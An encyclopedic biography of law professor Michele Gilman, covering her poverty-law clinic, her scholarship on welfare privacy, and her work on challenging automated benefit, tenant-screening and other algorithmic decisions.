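# Michele Gilman: poverty lawyer, clinical teacher and scholar of data and inequality

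## Education, early practice and the Baltimore law clinic

Michele Estrin Gilman is an American law professor who writes about how poor people are affected when governments and businesses use software to make decisions about them. She holds the Venable chair at the University of Baltimore School of Law and directs one of its clinics, a course in which students represent real clients under a professor's supervision. Her field is poverty law, which is non-criminal legal work for people with little money, such as eviction, debt and benefits cases. Lawyers and researchers read her work on automated decisions because her clients are subject to so many of them. Gilman (2020) notes in *Poverty Lawgorithms*, a guide for legal aid lawyers, that every US state uses automated systems to determine who qualifies for public benefits. Yet in an informal national survey she cites there, 45 percent of legal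 services staff did not know whether such systems affected their clients. Although she is not a computer scientist, she was a program chair of the Association for Computing Machinery's 2026 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to her University of Baltimore School of Law profile.

### Education and early practice

Gilman earned a degree in communications from Duke University in 1990 and a law degree from the University of Michigan in 1993. At Michigan she enrolled in three clinics, on women and the law, family law and immigration. She was also a note editor of the *Michigan Law Review*, which published her student article on whether the Civil Rights Act of 1991 applied to cases already pending. She won the prize for the best student contribution to that volume.

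Gilman first clerked for a year for Judge Frank A. Kaufman of the federal trial court in Maryland, according to her curriculum vitae at the University of Baltimore School of Law. She then spent two years (1994–1996) as an associate at Arnold & Porter in Washington, where she worked on product liability, employment discrimination and labor law, and federal Indian law. In 1997 she joined the Voting Section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division as a trial attorney. She investigated and litigated voting rights violations, monitored elections and reviewed changes in state voting rules for compliance with the Voting Rights Act. None of these jobs was in poverty law in the usual sense, though her Justice Department work involved checking how governments treat people with little power over them.

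She moved to Baltimore in 1998 as a fellow and has stayed, apart from visiting posts elsewhere. After two years as a fellow and one as a visiting professor, she became an assistant professor in 2001, an associate professor in 2004 and a full professor in 2009, and she received the Venable chair in 2015. She has directed the Civil Advocacy Clinic since 2004 and was also director of clinical education at the University of Baltimore School of Law from 2016 to 2019. She was associate dean for faculty research and development from 2021 to 2023 and again in 2024–2025. She no longer holds that post, and the school's *Center on Applied Feminism* page now lists her colleague Margaret Johnson in it.

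Outside the clinic, Gilman teaches evidence, administrative law and a seminar on law and poverty. This combination is useful for her later work on data and inequality. A client who loses benefits because of a computer's output needs a lawyer who knows both administrative law, which governs how agencies may reach decisions, and evidence law, which governs what a court may rely on in reviewing a disputed fact.

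### Benefit hearings and the missing lawyer

The main protection for people in that position comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The case began with New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified first had to discuss the matter with the recipient. If the caseworker still wanted to end the payments and a supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could submit a written statement but could not appear in person or question adverse witnesses. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped.

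The Court held that a state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments. A state may sometimes act first and hear objections later, for instance when it disqualifies a government contractor. The Court reasoned that welfare is different because someone wrongly cut off loses "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to find food and rent money makes it harder to fight the decision. The government's interest in saving money and staff time did not outweigh this harm. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and argue the case orally. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must state the reasons and evidence for the outcome.

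All of this assumes that someone can explain why the agency acted. A recipient in 1970 could question the caseworker, but it is much less clear how to cross-examine a computer program. Gilman titled a 2023 keynote lecture "Due Process and the New Digital Dystopia".

In *Goldberg*, the Court also said that recipients may bring a lawyer to the hearing, but that the state need not supply one. American law gives poor people a right to a publicly funded lawyer when they face serious criminal charges, but no general right to one in civil cases, even when they could lose their home or the money for food, so most people manage alone. Low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, with more than nine in ten of the civil legal problems they reported, according to a Legal Services Corporation report cited in the University of Baltimore's *UBalt's clinical law program establishes a lasting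 community legacy*.

Maryland households with less than half the state's median income may qualify for a free lawyer in eviction cases under the Access to Counsel in Evictions program, according to the Maryland Department of Housing and Community Development's *Tenants' Bill of Rights*. State senator Shelly Hettleman, quoted in Renters United Maryland's *Maryland Renters and Advocates Hold Press Conference*, credited the program with preventing more than 3,000 evictions. She said that about 96 percent of landlords had a lawyer in court and that tenants rarely did. Hettleman gave these figures while advocating for permanent funding, but the imbalance they describe is typical of poverty law.

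### The Saul Ewing Civil Advocacy Clinic

Gilman's clinic represents low-income people and community organizations that could not otherwise afford a lawyer. A court rule, Maryland Rule 19-220, allows law students to represent clients under faculty supervision. The clinic's cases cover housing, consumer debt, employment, education, disability and public benefits. Students interview and advise clients, investigate the facts, negotiate with the other side, draft court papers and argue cases before state and federal courts and agencies, sometimes on appeal.

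Alongside their casework, students attend a three-hour weekly seminar on lawyering skills and poverty law, according to the University of Baltimore School of Law's *Saul Ewing Civil Advocacy Clinic* page. Their training in trial advocacy ends with a mock trial before guest judges. The school fills places in the clinic by lottery. Gilman shares the teaching with Daniel Hatcher, a professor, and Patrick Grubel, a clinical teaching fellow.

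The recent cases on the University of Baltimore School of Law's *Law Clinics* page give a fair idea of the work. Students have defended people against debt collectors who had the facts wrong, and elderly tenants against unsupported claims from former landlords. They have also represented people who wanted to clear a criminal record so that they could get a job, parents appealing a denial of their children's Social Security benefits, and a client who had won a judgment against a landlord who then moved abroad. Many of these disputes involve a record that is wrong or that continues to affect someone for years. Later home-care and eviction cases involved the same kind of problem, but software was also part of it.

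Similar cases recur, so the clinic also works on the rules that produce them. Students testify before the Maryland General Assembly on bills that affect their clients. A student who has seen the same unfair practice in several cases can describe it at a hearing, which a lawyer with no clients could not do. Students have also taught legal rights sessions in homeless shelters and interviewed inmates at the Baltimore City Detention Center to monitor health care there.

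The clinic is deliberately small. Jaime Alison Lee, who oversees experiential education at the school, told the university's magazine that the clinics avoid a caseload like that of a legal aid office and choose difficult cases that need a lot of attention. This suits the students and the clients who get in, but it does very little to narrow the overall gap in representation. It also means that Gilman's docket is a handful of hard cases, from which she can learn how a system fails but not how often.

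### How she supervises students

Clinical teachers have long argued about how much to tell their students. The standard ideal is nondirective supervision, in which the teacher guides students toward a solution without giving them the answer, on the theory that adults learn best from experience. Students plan a task, perform it and reflect on it, meeting the supervisor in teams of two to four along the way. Gilman's *Ten Empowering Strategies for Nondirective Clinical Supervision* (2024) accepts this ideal but criticizes how teachers practice it. In several decades of training new clinical teachers, she has seen supervision turn into a "meandering series of Socratic questions", with students trying to guess what the professor has in mind.

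Her remedy is more concrete exercises. Before a hearing, the team can rehearse it, with students playing the judge, the witnesses and the opposing lawyer. Even a first phone call to a client can be worth rehearsing, since many students find the telephone frightening. For harder choices, she has students write out the client's goals, the options and their strengths and weaknesses, then predict outcomes, note what they still need to find out, and choose. When a legal rule comes up, everyone reads the text, because paraphrasing from memory can quickly lead to malpractice. In another exercise, the team searches online for an opponent's earlier lawsuits and corporate records, or looks at satellite pictures of a disputed property. Gilman's reason is that law schools mostly teach from appellate opinions, which supply the facts, so students never see how a lawyer finds them.

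Gilman also uses legal theory in her teaching, and her example is a welfare case. She gave the students handling it the work of Martha Fineman, a legal theorist who argues that everyone is vulnerable and that this justifies more support from the state. The reading helped them see how the "welfare queen" stereotype affected the client's situation. It also helped them shift the fact finder's attention from the client's supposed failings to what society owes families. Gilman did not assign it to the whole class because the clinic has a general practice and limited seminar time, and the theory mattered most to the team on the welfare case.

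Gilman concedes that clients need good lawyering today and that letting beginners find their own way is slow. She writes that most clinical teachers give more direction early in the semester, when a deadline is close or when a student is struggling, and she prefers to think of directiveness as a spectrum. She bases her case for the ten techniques on her own observation and on other clinicians' writing. She does not compare students taught in different ways, or the results for their clients, so the article is best read as the advice of an experienced teacher.

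### Public service and the Georgetown year

Gilman has co-directed the school's Center on Applied Feminism since 2008. The center applies feminist legal theory to legal practice and uses experience from practice to revise the theory. It holds conferences and sponsors a course taught by a different professor each week.

Her public service has focused on issues similar to the clinic's. From 2004 to 2014 she sat on the board of the Public Justice Center, a Maryland legal advocacy organization that defends renters facing eviction and seeks changes in eviction law. She was its president for the last three of those years. Since 2020 she has taken part in Renters United Maryland, a coalition of tenant organizers, legal services groups and community organizations whose first stated principle is that housing is a human right.

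By then technology had become a large part of her work, through a 2019–2020 fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. In 2023–2024 she was a visiting professor at Georgetown and acting director of its Communications and Technology Law Clinic. Georgetown Law's *Our History* describes the clinic as the country's oldest technology policy clinic and traces it to a center that Albert H. Kramer founded in 1969. The group that the clinic grew out of helped secure the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and its implementation.

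The job differed a good deal from the one in Baltimore. Georgetown Law's *Communications & Technology Law Clinic* (2020) information sheet describes eight students a semester representing nonprofits before federal agencies and courts to press for regulations and enforcement. A Baltimore student might try to get one tenant's record corrected, while a Georgetown student might ask a federal agency to change the rules for everyone who sells such records. Gilman's writing on technology draws on both kinds of work, and in 2026 she added a comparison with European law during a fellowship in Bochum, Germany.

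### What counts as an automated decision

An algorithm is a set of well-defined instructions, usually for a computer. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person that an official or a business used to make. It is hard to settle which systems fit the second definition. When New York City set up a panel to study its own systems, the members couldn't agree for months on what to include, and asked whether an Excel spreadsheet might count. The legal scholar Rashida Richardson, in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022), argues that existing legal definitions do not adequately describe how agencies use these systems or how they affect people. Her own description covers technology that aids human decisions as well as technology that replaces them, which matters in a benefits office, where an official may still sign the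 decision letter.

For a lawyer, the more useful question is how the software reaches its result. In *Poverty Lawgorithms*, Gilman separates two broad, partly overlapping types. In a rule-based system, programmers write the steps in advance and the computer follows them exactly. Her example is a food stamp calculator, which applies a formula to facts about a household and always gives the same amount for the same facts. In machine learning, the computer searches a large set of past data for correlations and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Some benefit fraud detection systems work this way, flagging claims that fit a pattern the software has identified as suspicious. Designers of a machine learning system can't foresee every result, but they share responsibility for the results because they choose the data, the model and the goal.

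The two types tend to fail in different ways. A common fault with fixed rules is that a programmer misreads a complicated regulation, and the software repeats the mistake for every household with the same facts. A lawyer can look for this by comparing the program's steps with the regulation. A learned model may have no such steps to compare, so the lawyer has to ask what data it learned from, whether those data contain errors or old discrimination, and how many false accusations its designers were willing to accept. Some legal standards are hard to express in code of either type. Benefits law is full of words such as "reasonable" and "necessary", and Gilman doubts that a programmer can turn them into instructions, because applying them takes human judgment.

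## How clinic cases and welfare-privacy research led her to automated decisions

In one of the clinic's cases, Maryland had let software decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. Gilman described the case in October 2020 in *Lawgorithms*, an online Data & Society talk with Meredith Broussard, a New York University journalism professor who wrote a book on how computers misunderstand the world.

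### A cut that nobody at the hearing could explain

The client was an elderly disabled woman. Maryland's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for aides to help her at home, and the state had halved her hours of care. The cut baffled the clinic because she was getting sicker with age and needed more care. Gilman and her students could not find out the reason until the due process hearing before an administrative law judge. The state's expert witness, a nurse, testified that the cut came from an algorithm the state had bought from an outside vendor. The nurse could not say what data the algorithm used, which factors it considered or how it weighed them.

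The client had much of what *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires, including a hearing and a witness to question. But cross-examination works best on someone who made a choice. A lawyer can ask a caseworker what she saw on her visit, which rule she applied and why she discounted the doctor's letter, and a weak answer helps the client. The nurse had made none of the choices that mattered, so questioning her could show only that she did not know. Gilman objects that the state can "hide behind" the algorithm and disclaim responsibility for the people in its care.

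The clinic also learned of the algorithm too late to do much about it. With a few weeks' warning, a lawyer could ask for the vendor's contract and the user manual. Broussard recommends starting with these, because they often explain in plain language how a program calculates a score. The lawyer could also look for a witness who understands them. Even then, the judge may not be persuaded. Gilman said she had appeared before judges who thought automated decisions superior to any other evidence she could present.

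She did not say how the case ended. Nobody at the hearing could tell whether the formula had misapplied Maryland's rules or the rules themselves were too strict, and a lawyer would fight these two problems differently.

### A court filing that outlives the case

In the same talk, Gilman described a family whose eviction trial was a few weeks away. The parents had lost jobs and working hours in the pandemic, had each been sick with COVID, and had fallen behind on the rent. Gilman thought the family had good defenses because the home was unsafe. But tenant screening companies had already used software to copy the eviction filing from the public court docket.

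These companies sell landlords a report on each applicant, often with a score that resembles a credit score. They use secret formulas to combine the person's past addresses, civil and criminal cases, and credit history. Most landlords rely on these reports, according to Gilman, and applicants usually don't know they have been screened. The family might therefore apply for one apartment after another and never learn why the landlords turned them down.

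A tenant who wins an eviction case may still have trouble renting another home. The judge decides only whether the landlord may evict the family. The tenant-screening company is not a party to the case, and it records that the landlord filed one, which remains true whoever wins. If the company never checks the docket again for the outcome, its report shows only the lawsuit. Even if the report includes the outcome, the next landlord can see that the tenant was once in court, and a landlord with several applicants may not bother to find out why.

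Errors make things worse, because companies match court records to people by name and can attribute a stranger's eviction to a tenant with a similar name. They also leave out how cases ended and keep obsolete records. A tenant who never sees the report can't correct these errors. In *Digital Justice*, an article for the law school's magazine, McCausland reports that Gilman also worries that a pandemic eviction claim could follow a tenant for years, even if the federal moratorium on evictions covered it.

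Discrimination law offers little help because, as Gilman pointed out in the talk, it does not protect people from being rejected for being poor. She would rather keep the records from the companies. Some jurisdictions seal certain eviction records, but in 2020 they were a minority, and Gilman wants sealing to be automatic because few tenants have a lawyer to request it. Sealing would also hide some accurate records from landlords. The case for it is that tenants can correct individual reports only if they know about them.

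The Medicaid client at least got a hearing, because a state had cut her benefit. The family had no similar right against a screening company, because the Constitution's due process guarantee binds only the government.

### From private contractors to home searches

Gilman had written about that boundary in 2001, in an article on states that hired private companies to run their welfare programs, as the 1996 federal welfare reform allowed. The reform also expected recipients to work, so front-line staff, who had mostly confirmed eligibility and issued checks, now counseled people and used far more discretion. Gilman worried that courts might treat the contractors as private parties, in which case recipients could lose the constitutional protection they would have had against state employees. She looked for other protections in statutes, the contracts themselves and equitable claims, which ask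 a court for a fair remedy where ordinary legal rules provide none. The article was about decisions made by a company's staff, but a similar problem of who must answer to the recipient arises when a state buys an algorithm.

Gilman then turned to privacy in her essay "Welfare, Privacy, and Feminism," which University of Baltimore Law Forum's *Throwback Thursday* (2016) dates to March 2008. Feminists of the 1960s and 1970s had attacked the idea that the home was a private sphere beyond the law's concern, because it left women exposed to abuse. They had also demanded privacy for reproductive choices. Gilman objected that both arguments tended to overlook poor women, who had to accept home inspections, fingerprinting and questions about their intimate relationships to get benefits. She called for a new conception of privacy that included these women's voices.

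In *The Class Differential in Privacy Law*, Gilman (2012) developed this into a general argument that poor Americans experience privacy differently from people with money, and that the law reinforces the difference. Her main example is Rocio Sanchez, who applied for welfare in San Diego County in June 2000 to support her baby daughter after separating from her husband. A month later, a fraud investigator from the district attorney's office arrived unannounced. County policy required the visit even though nobody suspected her of fraud. The investigator asked why the marriage had ended, searched her bedroom closet and then questioned the neighbors. A few days later, he found her cleaning her former home, searched its empty drawers and told her to pull papers out of her husband's trash. The county approved her application two months later.

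Sanchez joined a class action against the county and lost. The federal appeals court relied on *Wyman v. James*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court upheld home visits by welfare caseworkers. The Court had reasoned that the visits were not searches, because recipients consented to them. It added that even if they were searches, they were reasonable, because the state wanted to prevent fraud, protect children and help the family, and no criminal penalty followed from a visit. When the appeals court refused to rehear the Sanchez case, seven of its judges dissented and called the decision "nothing less than an attack on the poor".

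Gilman doubts that someone who would otherwise go hungry can consent freely. She also criticizes how the Supreme Court treated the evidence in *Wyman*. The Court gave little weight to sworn statements from twelve recipients, who described how caseworkers embarrassed them in front of guests and asked personal questions in front of their children. But it used the mother's social services file, which was not trial evidence, to suggest that her son had been abused. Gilman (2016) wrote about the case again in *Privacy as a Luxury Not for the Poor*, her contribution to the collection *The Poverty Law Canon*, whose editors placed *Goldberg* under "Victories" and *Wyman* under "Losses".

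Gilman accepts that a benefits program has to check who qualifies. She disputes how much intrusion the risk of fraud justifies, and she thinks officials exaggerate that risk. She reports that when New York City fingerprinted 148,000 welfare recipients, it found 43 cases of people claiming twice. That count may understate the risk, since fingerprinting may have deterred others from trying. Still, her comparison with graduate students is hard to rebut, since they take government loans without having their homes searched.

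The 2012 article also explains why privacy law does so little for poor people. Middle-class people mostly worry that a company will sell their information or a thief will steal it. Poor people are often humiliated earlier, when an official or employer collects it. American privacy statutes generally follow principles that a federal department set out in 1973, which bar secret record systems, let people see and correct their records, and limit the use of information for new purposes. These principles don't govern how an agency may gather the information. The Constitution protects only "reasonable" expectations of privacy, and courts have held that people who seek benefits can expect less privacy. The common law mostly addresses damage to reputation. Gilman proposes making equality between classes a central concern of privacy law, partly by requiring fair and respectful methods of collecting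 data.

Computers play a smaller part in this 2012 article than in Gilman's later work. She describes agencies checking applicants against government and commercial databases, and electronic payment systems that let officials see how recipients spend their benefits. But she also treats data matching as a less intrusive alternative to fingerprinting and home visits, which she argues are unnecessary because the government can catch double claims by matching Social Security numbers.

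### Too much data and too little

Five years later she was much warier of it. Madden, Gilman and colleagues (2017) write in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* that the databases used for benefits are full of outdated, inaccurate and incomplete records, and that thousands of people have lost benefits as a result. Mary Madden of Data & Society led the survey at the center of the article, and Karen Levy of Cornell and Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina were the other coauthors.

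In November and December 2015, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 3,000 American adults, in English or Spanish. The researchers included extra people with household incomes below $40,000 so they could compare income groups, then weighted the results to match the population. The margin of error for the full sample was 2.7 percentage points.

The largest gap was in how people got online. Among internet users with a smartphone, 63 percent of those with household incomes below $20,000 mostly used the phone, compared with 21 percent of those at $100,000 or more. This matters because phones produce detailed location records, and the authors found that privacy controls in mobile apps were inconsistent. Poorer social media users also took fewer precautions and felt less sure of themselves:

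| Social media users who... | Income under $20,000 | Income $20,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| had limited who could see what they post | 65% | 79% |
| had avoided sending sensitive information online | 52% | 63% |
| had set their browser to refuse cookies or warn of them | 47% | 58% |
| felt they knew enough about managing privacy settings | 65% | 77% |
| thought it would be difficult to find tools to protect their information | 25% | 15% |

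The article describes a "matrix" of vulnerabilities because these disadvantages overlap with older ones. Suppose an employer's screening software looks at a job applicant's social media. An applicant who has not restricted her posts exposes more information about herself. The software may also judge her by her contacts, who are more likely to include people with criminal records if she lives in a poor and heavily policed neighborhood. If it rejects her because of a mistake, she probably can't afford a lawyer. The article traces problems like these through hiring, college admissions and policing, and finds few laws that would help.

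The survey supports the first part of this argument better than the rest. It measured habits and confidence, and the authors concede that people can hardly know which piece of data lost them a job, and that age and education may explain some of the differences between income groups. They think better digital skills would help a little but would leave individuals to fight a problem that institutions create. They are only slightly more hopeful about extending hearing rights to decisions based on big data. Public benefits hearings have had too few lawyers and a demeaning process, and hearing complaints one by one can hide a fault that affects everyone. The authors therefore want regular reviews of the algorithms themselves.

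In *The Surveillance Gap* (2018), Gilman and Rebecca Green, a law professor at William & Mary, turned to people about whom institutions keep too few records: undocumented immigrants, day laborers, homeless people and people with felony convictions. A laborer with no pay stubs will struggle to prove that an employer withheld wages. When Virginia's governor tried to restore the vote to people with felony convictions, his office could not find thousands of them, although the prison and parole systems had once known where they were. Missing records also affect policy. The US census has long undercounted renters, children and racial minorities, and census-related data guided the distribution of nearly $447 billion in federal assistance in fiscal year 2008.

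This argument was unusual. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, scholars in the field usually see privacy in poor communities as "violently absent". Gilman and Green reject the obvious remedy of collecting more data, because some people stay out of the records to protect themselves. They want these people to have more control over their lives and more dignity. Gilman's 2012 article gives an example of why this is difficult. Shelters and other services may ask homeless people about HIV, mental illness and domestic violence, and federal rules let the police obtain some personal data with an oral request. A person who refuses to answer may be avoiding a real danger, but also loses access to help and disappears from the figures that planners use.

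### What led her to the subject

In the 2020 talk, Gilman said she wrote her new guide for poverty lawyers because she saw her clients "trapped in all sorts of data webs that they can't escape". This is a convincing explanation of the guide, since a lawyer who first hears of an algorithm in the middle of a hearing has good reason to warn other lawyers.

It explains less fully how she came to the subject. The eviction case arose in the pandemic, after her fellowship at Data & Society had begun in 2019. The home-care case could have come earlier, but she gave no date for it. A 2017 article weakly suggests that it came after that year. In the article, Gilman, Madden and two colleagues wrote that explaining a denial of government benefits is "fairly straightforward", because agencies usually apply objective criteria. Gilman would probably not have agreed to that sentence after hearing the nurse's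 testimony, but she was only one of four authors, and the passage is mainly about employers and colleges.

Gilman was writing about the privacy of welfare recipients by 2008 and about predictive software by 2017. She connected the two in a May 2019 JURIST commentary, *Voices of the Poor Must Be Heard in the Data Privacy Debate*. She recalled the investigators who went through poor mothers' closets and trash cans, and wrote that technology had "turbo-charged" the state's control over poor citizens by letting computers decide who gets benefits.

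Clients may have influenced the earlier research too. Gilman had worked at the law school since 1998, before she published any of these articles, so the two influences cannot be separated by dates alone. But her main example in 2012, Rocio Sanchez, came from a California lawsuit, not the clinic. Most likely, her research on welfare and privacy led her to data systems, and her clients' cases then persuaded her to write for the lawyers who had to fight them.

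## The research fellowship, the guide for poverty lawyers and public participation

Gilman wrote her guide for poverty lawyers at Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies how data and automation affect society. She sat on its research advisory board from 2015 to 2017, the years of Madden's privacy survey and their joint article, and returned as a faculty fellow in 2019–2020. Its *Michele Gilman* profile now lists her as an affiliate. The fellowship period produced two long works, both in 2020. The guide, *Poverty Lawgorithms*, is for lawyers who already have a client in trouble, and a law review article on European privacy rules is mainly for legislators.

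### A guide organized by type of case

*Poverty Lawgorithms* has chapters on consumer law, family law, housing, public benefits, education and workers' rights, and ends with a section on immigration surveillance. It leaves out criminal cases, where lawyers had been challenging algorithms for longer. The arrangement by area of law suits a lawyer who has an eviction case but does not know that software plays a part in it.

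One eviction can involve several of these chapters. In a blog post about the guide, Gilman imagines Brenda, a restaurant cook who loses her job in the pandemic and is still waiting for unemployment benefits months later. Her landlord sues for the unpaid rent and wins. The judgment damages her credit report and appears in the reports employers use to sort job applicants. A housing lawyer who thinks only about the apartment will miss the harm to Brenda's chances of getting a loan or a job.

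The housing chapter shows how practical the guide is. An applicant who loses an apartment because of a tenant screening report has a federal right to get information about the report and correct its mistakes, so the lawyer can start there. She can then check whether the landlord automatically rejects everyone with an eviction record, which Gilman thinks probably violates the Fair Housing Act, and whether a local law seals such records. Gilman's examples of success include a 2017 settlement in which a landlord dropped an automatic ban, and a screening company's $3 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2018 after it carelessly matched renters to other people's criminal records. Lawyers can use these as models, but a settlement does not bind other landlords or companies.

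Six principles apply in every chapter:

1. Digital systems affect legal services clients, whether or not their lawyers notice.
2. Computers are not magic, because people choose the data, the goals and the acceptable rate of error.
3. Judges and juries may trust a computer's result more than their own judgment.
4. Vendors will claim that their algorithms are trade secrets.
5. Lawyers do not need to write code to challenge these systems.
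6. Technology also helps poor people and their lawyers.

Gilman's evidence for the first principle comes from an informal survey in which 45 percent of legal services staff were unsure whether automated decisions affected their clients. None of them believed that benefits applications "very frequently" involved automation or AI. Gilman thinks the true rate of automated eligibility decisions is far higher, possibly 100 percent. She does not say who ran the survey or how many people answered, so the figures are only a rough sign of what lawyers know. Someone who thought automation was fairly common could also have chosen a milder answer than "very frequently", which makes the second result less striking than it looks. The 45 percent figure is more troubling because lawyers who don't suspect that an algorithm is involved won't ask about it.

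For the third principle, Gilman cites an experiment in which most people who believed they were in a burning room followed a robot toward an obscure route and ignored the clearly marked exits. She had met judges who seemed to defer to technology in the same way. She wants lawyers to persuade judges neither to trust an algorithm blindly nor to reject it completely.

Gilman means the fifth principle to reassure poverty lawyers. They already learn enough about lead paint or special education to argue about them in court, and she thinks software is no harder to learn. For the sixth, she mentions phone apps that record a worker's hours for a wage claim and programs that fill in petitions to clear a criminal record.

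### Answering a claim of trade secrecy

Suppose a state uses purchased software to cut a client's benefits, and her lawyer asks for the formula. The vendor objects, because state laws protect a company's nonpublic information if it provides a competitive advantage and the company has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The state may add that it signed a nondisclosure agreement. The lawyer can answer that the client has a constitutional right to know why the state acted and to contest its reasons, which she cannot do without knowing how her benefits were calculated. A contract between the state and a vendor cannot take away her rights.

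Gilman cites two federal cases in which courts put due process ahead of trade secrecy. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 Idaho case, involved an algorithm that set levels of Medicaid care. The other, a 2017 Texas case, involved performance ratings for Houston teachers. The Houston court reasoned that a vendor's wish for secrecy did not permit the school district, let alone require it, to disregard its teachers' constitutional rights. This reasoning limits the district but doesn't necessarily force the developer to publish anything. A government in that position could disclose enough for a fair hearing, or it could stop relying on the score and keep the algorithm secret.

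In the Data & Society talk with Broussard, Gilman said that some courts had ordered the release of code, sometimes with restrictions to keep it from the public, but that she could not interpret it without help. Broussard, who has a computer science background, replied that she had been waiting for years for a lawyer to bring her some. Lawyers do not always need the code, though. Gilman said that lawyers who won cases against state benefits systems had read the manuals and found where the programs misstated the law.

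This argument would not help a tenant against a private landlord, and Gilman notes that results in criminal cases have been more mixed. The lawyer also has to find out that an algorithm is involved, which the Maryland clinic did only at the hearing. The guide therefore recommends filing public records requests and monitoring what state and local governments buy.

### Whether computers are less biased than people

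In the October 2020 conversation, Gilman described her cases and explained the law, while Broussard explained the technology. Broussard said that machine learning is complicated statistics and that the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people into imagining a little brain inside the computer. She uses the word "technochauvinism" for the belief that technological solutions are superior to others, and applied it to the judges who had preferred a computer's result to Gilman's evidence.

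Gilman then raised the objection that people are prejudiced, so a computer might decide more fairly. Broussard called this a fantasy from science fiction. Her example was COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again, which she said "uniformly" predicted that Black people would and white people would not. That overstates the problem. COMPAS gives high and low scores to people of both races, and the main criticism is that it wrongly labels Black defendants as dangerous more often than white defendants. This is enough to show that software can discriminate, but not that it is worse than the judge it advises.

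Matthew Stubenberg, who teaches a coding course at Baltimore's law school, thinks an algorithm may be easier to fix than a judge. He told McCausland that a judge's bias is hard to measure and that correcting it is expensive and often ineffective, whereas someone can measure an algorithm's bias and "tweak that algorithm until it's more fair". Stubenberg also built a website that checks whether Maryland criminal records qualify for expungement and fills in the forms. People had used it for more than 118,000 expungements.

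An example in Gilman's guide supports him. A commercial health care algorithm selected white patients for more intensive care than similarly ill Black patients. It predicted future needs from past spending, and Black patients had spent less because they faced more barriers to care. When researchers stopped using past spending to predict need, the racial bias disappeared. It would be very hard to remove racial bias from a group of judges in the same way.

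But the researchers had to be able to examine the algorithm. Outsiders can't easily do this with a tenant screening company's secret formula, so Stubenberg's argument also supports the disclosure that Gilman wants. People would also reject some systems even if they worked equally well for everyone. In the same talk, Broussard cited the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who found that facial recognition performs worst on dark-skinned women. Buolamwini doesn't want the police to use even a more accurate version, because she thinks they would use it disproportionately against communities of color.

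### Borrowing from European privacy law

In *Five Privacy Principles (from the GDPR) the United States Should Adopt*, Gilman (2020) looks for rules that could help before a case reaches court. The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the European Union's main privacy law. It requires a legal basis for collecting personal data, whereas American law generally allows collection unless a specific law forbids it. Gilman picks out five parts of the GDPR that could help poor Americans: a right to an explanation, limits on fully automated decisions, a right to have data erased, public participation and strong enforcement.

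Americans already have a limited right to an explanation when a lender turns them down. The lender typically picks its reasons from a checklist of 24, such as "temporary or irregular employment". The notice does not explain how that factor affected the score, and one person's notice can't show that a system rejects a whole group more often. Gilman wants individuals to learn why they were rejected, and regulators and independent auditors to learn how the whole system works. This would help poverty lawyers, who could ask for an explanation before filing a lawsuit. At present, they can demand evidence from the other side only after they sue, and they need a good reason to think something went wrong before they can sue.

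The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. It is unclear how much a human must do to take a decision out of this category. Gilman argues that an employee who prints out the software's list of job applicants and schedules the interviews does not do enough, but that a judge who considers a COMPAS score in sentencing does, because the defendant can contest it. This distinction is uncomfortable because she also warns that judges defer too much to computers. She acknowledges the problem and suggests that defendants could challenge the scores on constitutional grounds instead.

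Her main example for the right to erasure is criminal records, which about a third of Americans have. Every state lets people clear some records, but data brokers may already have copied them and can keep selling the copies. Some scholars think the First Amendment's protection of speech rules out an American right to erasure. Gilman replies that the law already keeps health and financial records private, and she would not let anyone erase journalism. The comparison is imperfect, since medical files were never public and the United States has a long tradition of open criminal records, as she admits. Her proposal is strongest for records that a state has already agreed to clear.

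These rights would do little for poor people if they had to enforce them alone. European authorities can investigate complaints, stop unlawful processing and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's global turnover. California's 2020 privacy law, then the strongest in the country, did not cover government agencies, which matters a great deal to people who depend on public benefits. In an opinion article for *The Hill*, Gilman found that two Senate privacy bills also left out government agencies, and she called for a right to sue.

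The pandemic increased her concern about both public agencies and private companies. *Digital Barriers to Economic Justice in the Wake of COVID-19*, her 2021 report with Madden, describes the collapse of automated benefits systems, the spread of surveillance in workplaces and schools, and the profiling of people in financial distress. Gilman and Madden call for "regulation, re-tooling, or retirement" of technology that does not advance racial and economic justice, and for a process to decide whether some technologies should be built at all.

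### Giving affected people a say

Gilman thinks that the people a system will affect should take part in that decision. The GDPR offers a modest precedent by requiring organizations that plan high-risk data processing to assess the risks and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data they will use. Gilman wanted something much stronger. *Beyond Window Dressing* (2022) examined American laws that had required public participation for decades in areas such as environmental protection and anti-poverty programs.

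The next year, Gilman (2023) turned this research into a short policy brief, *Democratizing AI*. She defines participation as a chance for the people most likely to be affected to influence a system's design and use, "including decision-making power". One of her examples is Joe Clark, who lost a food service job in the pandemic and applied for unemployment benefits. He got online with a smartphone, but the website where he had to upload identity documents did not work fully on one. Testing the site with people like Clark would probably have revealed the fault, but the state could have done that without giving them any decision-making power.

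The case of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn is a better argument for sharing power. In 2019, the landlord told tenants of this rent-stabilized building that facial recognition would replace their keys. They worried that it would be less accurate for women and people of color, and that the landlord would use the data to evict them or share it with the police. They protested and filed a formal complaint with help from legal services lawyers, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman argues that consulting them first might have avoided the dispute. The tenants clearly understood the risks, but they won by organizing against the landlord, so their success is little evidence of how well a formal consultation would have worked.

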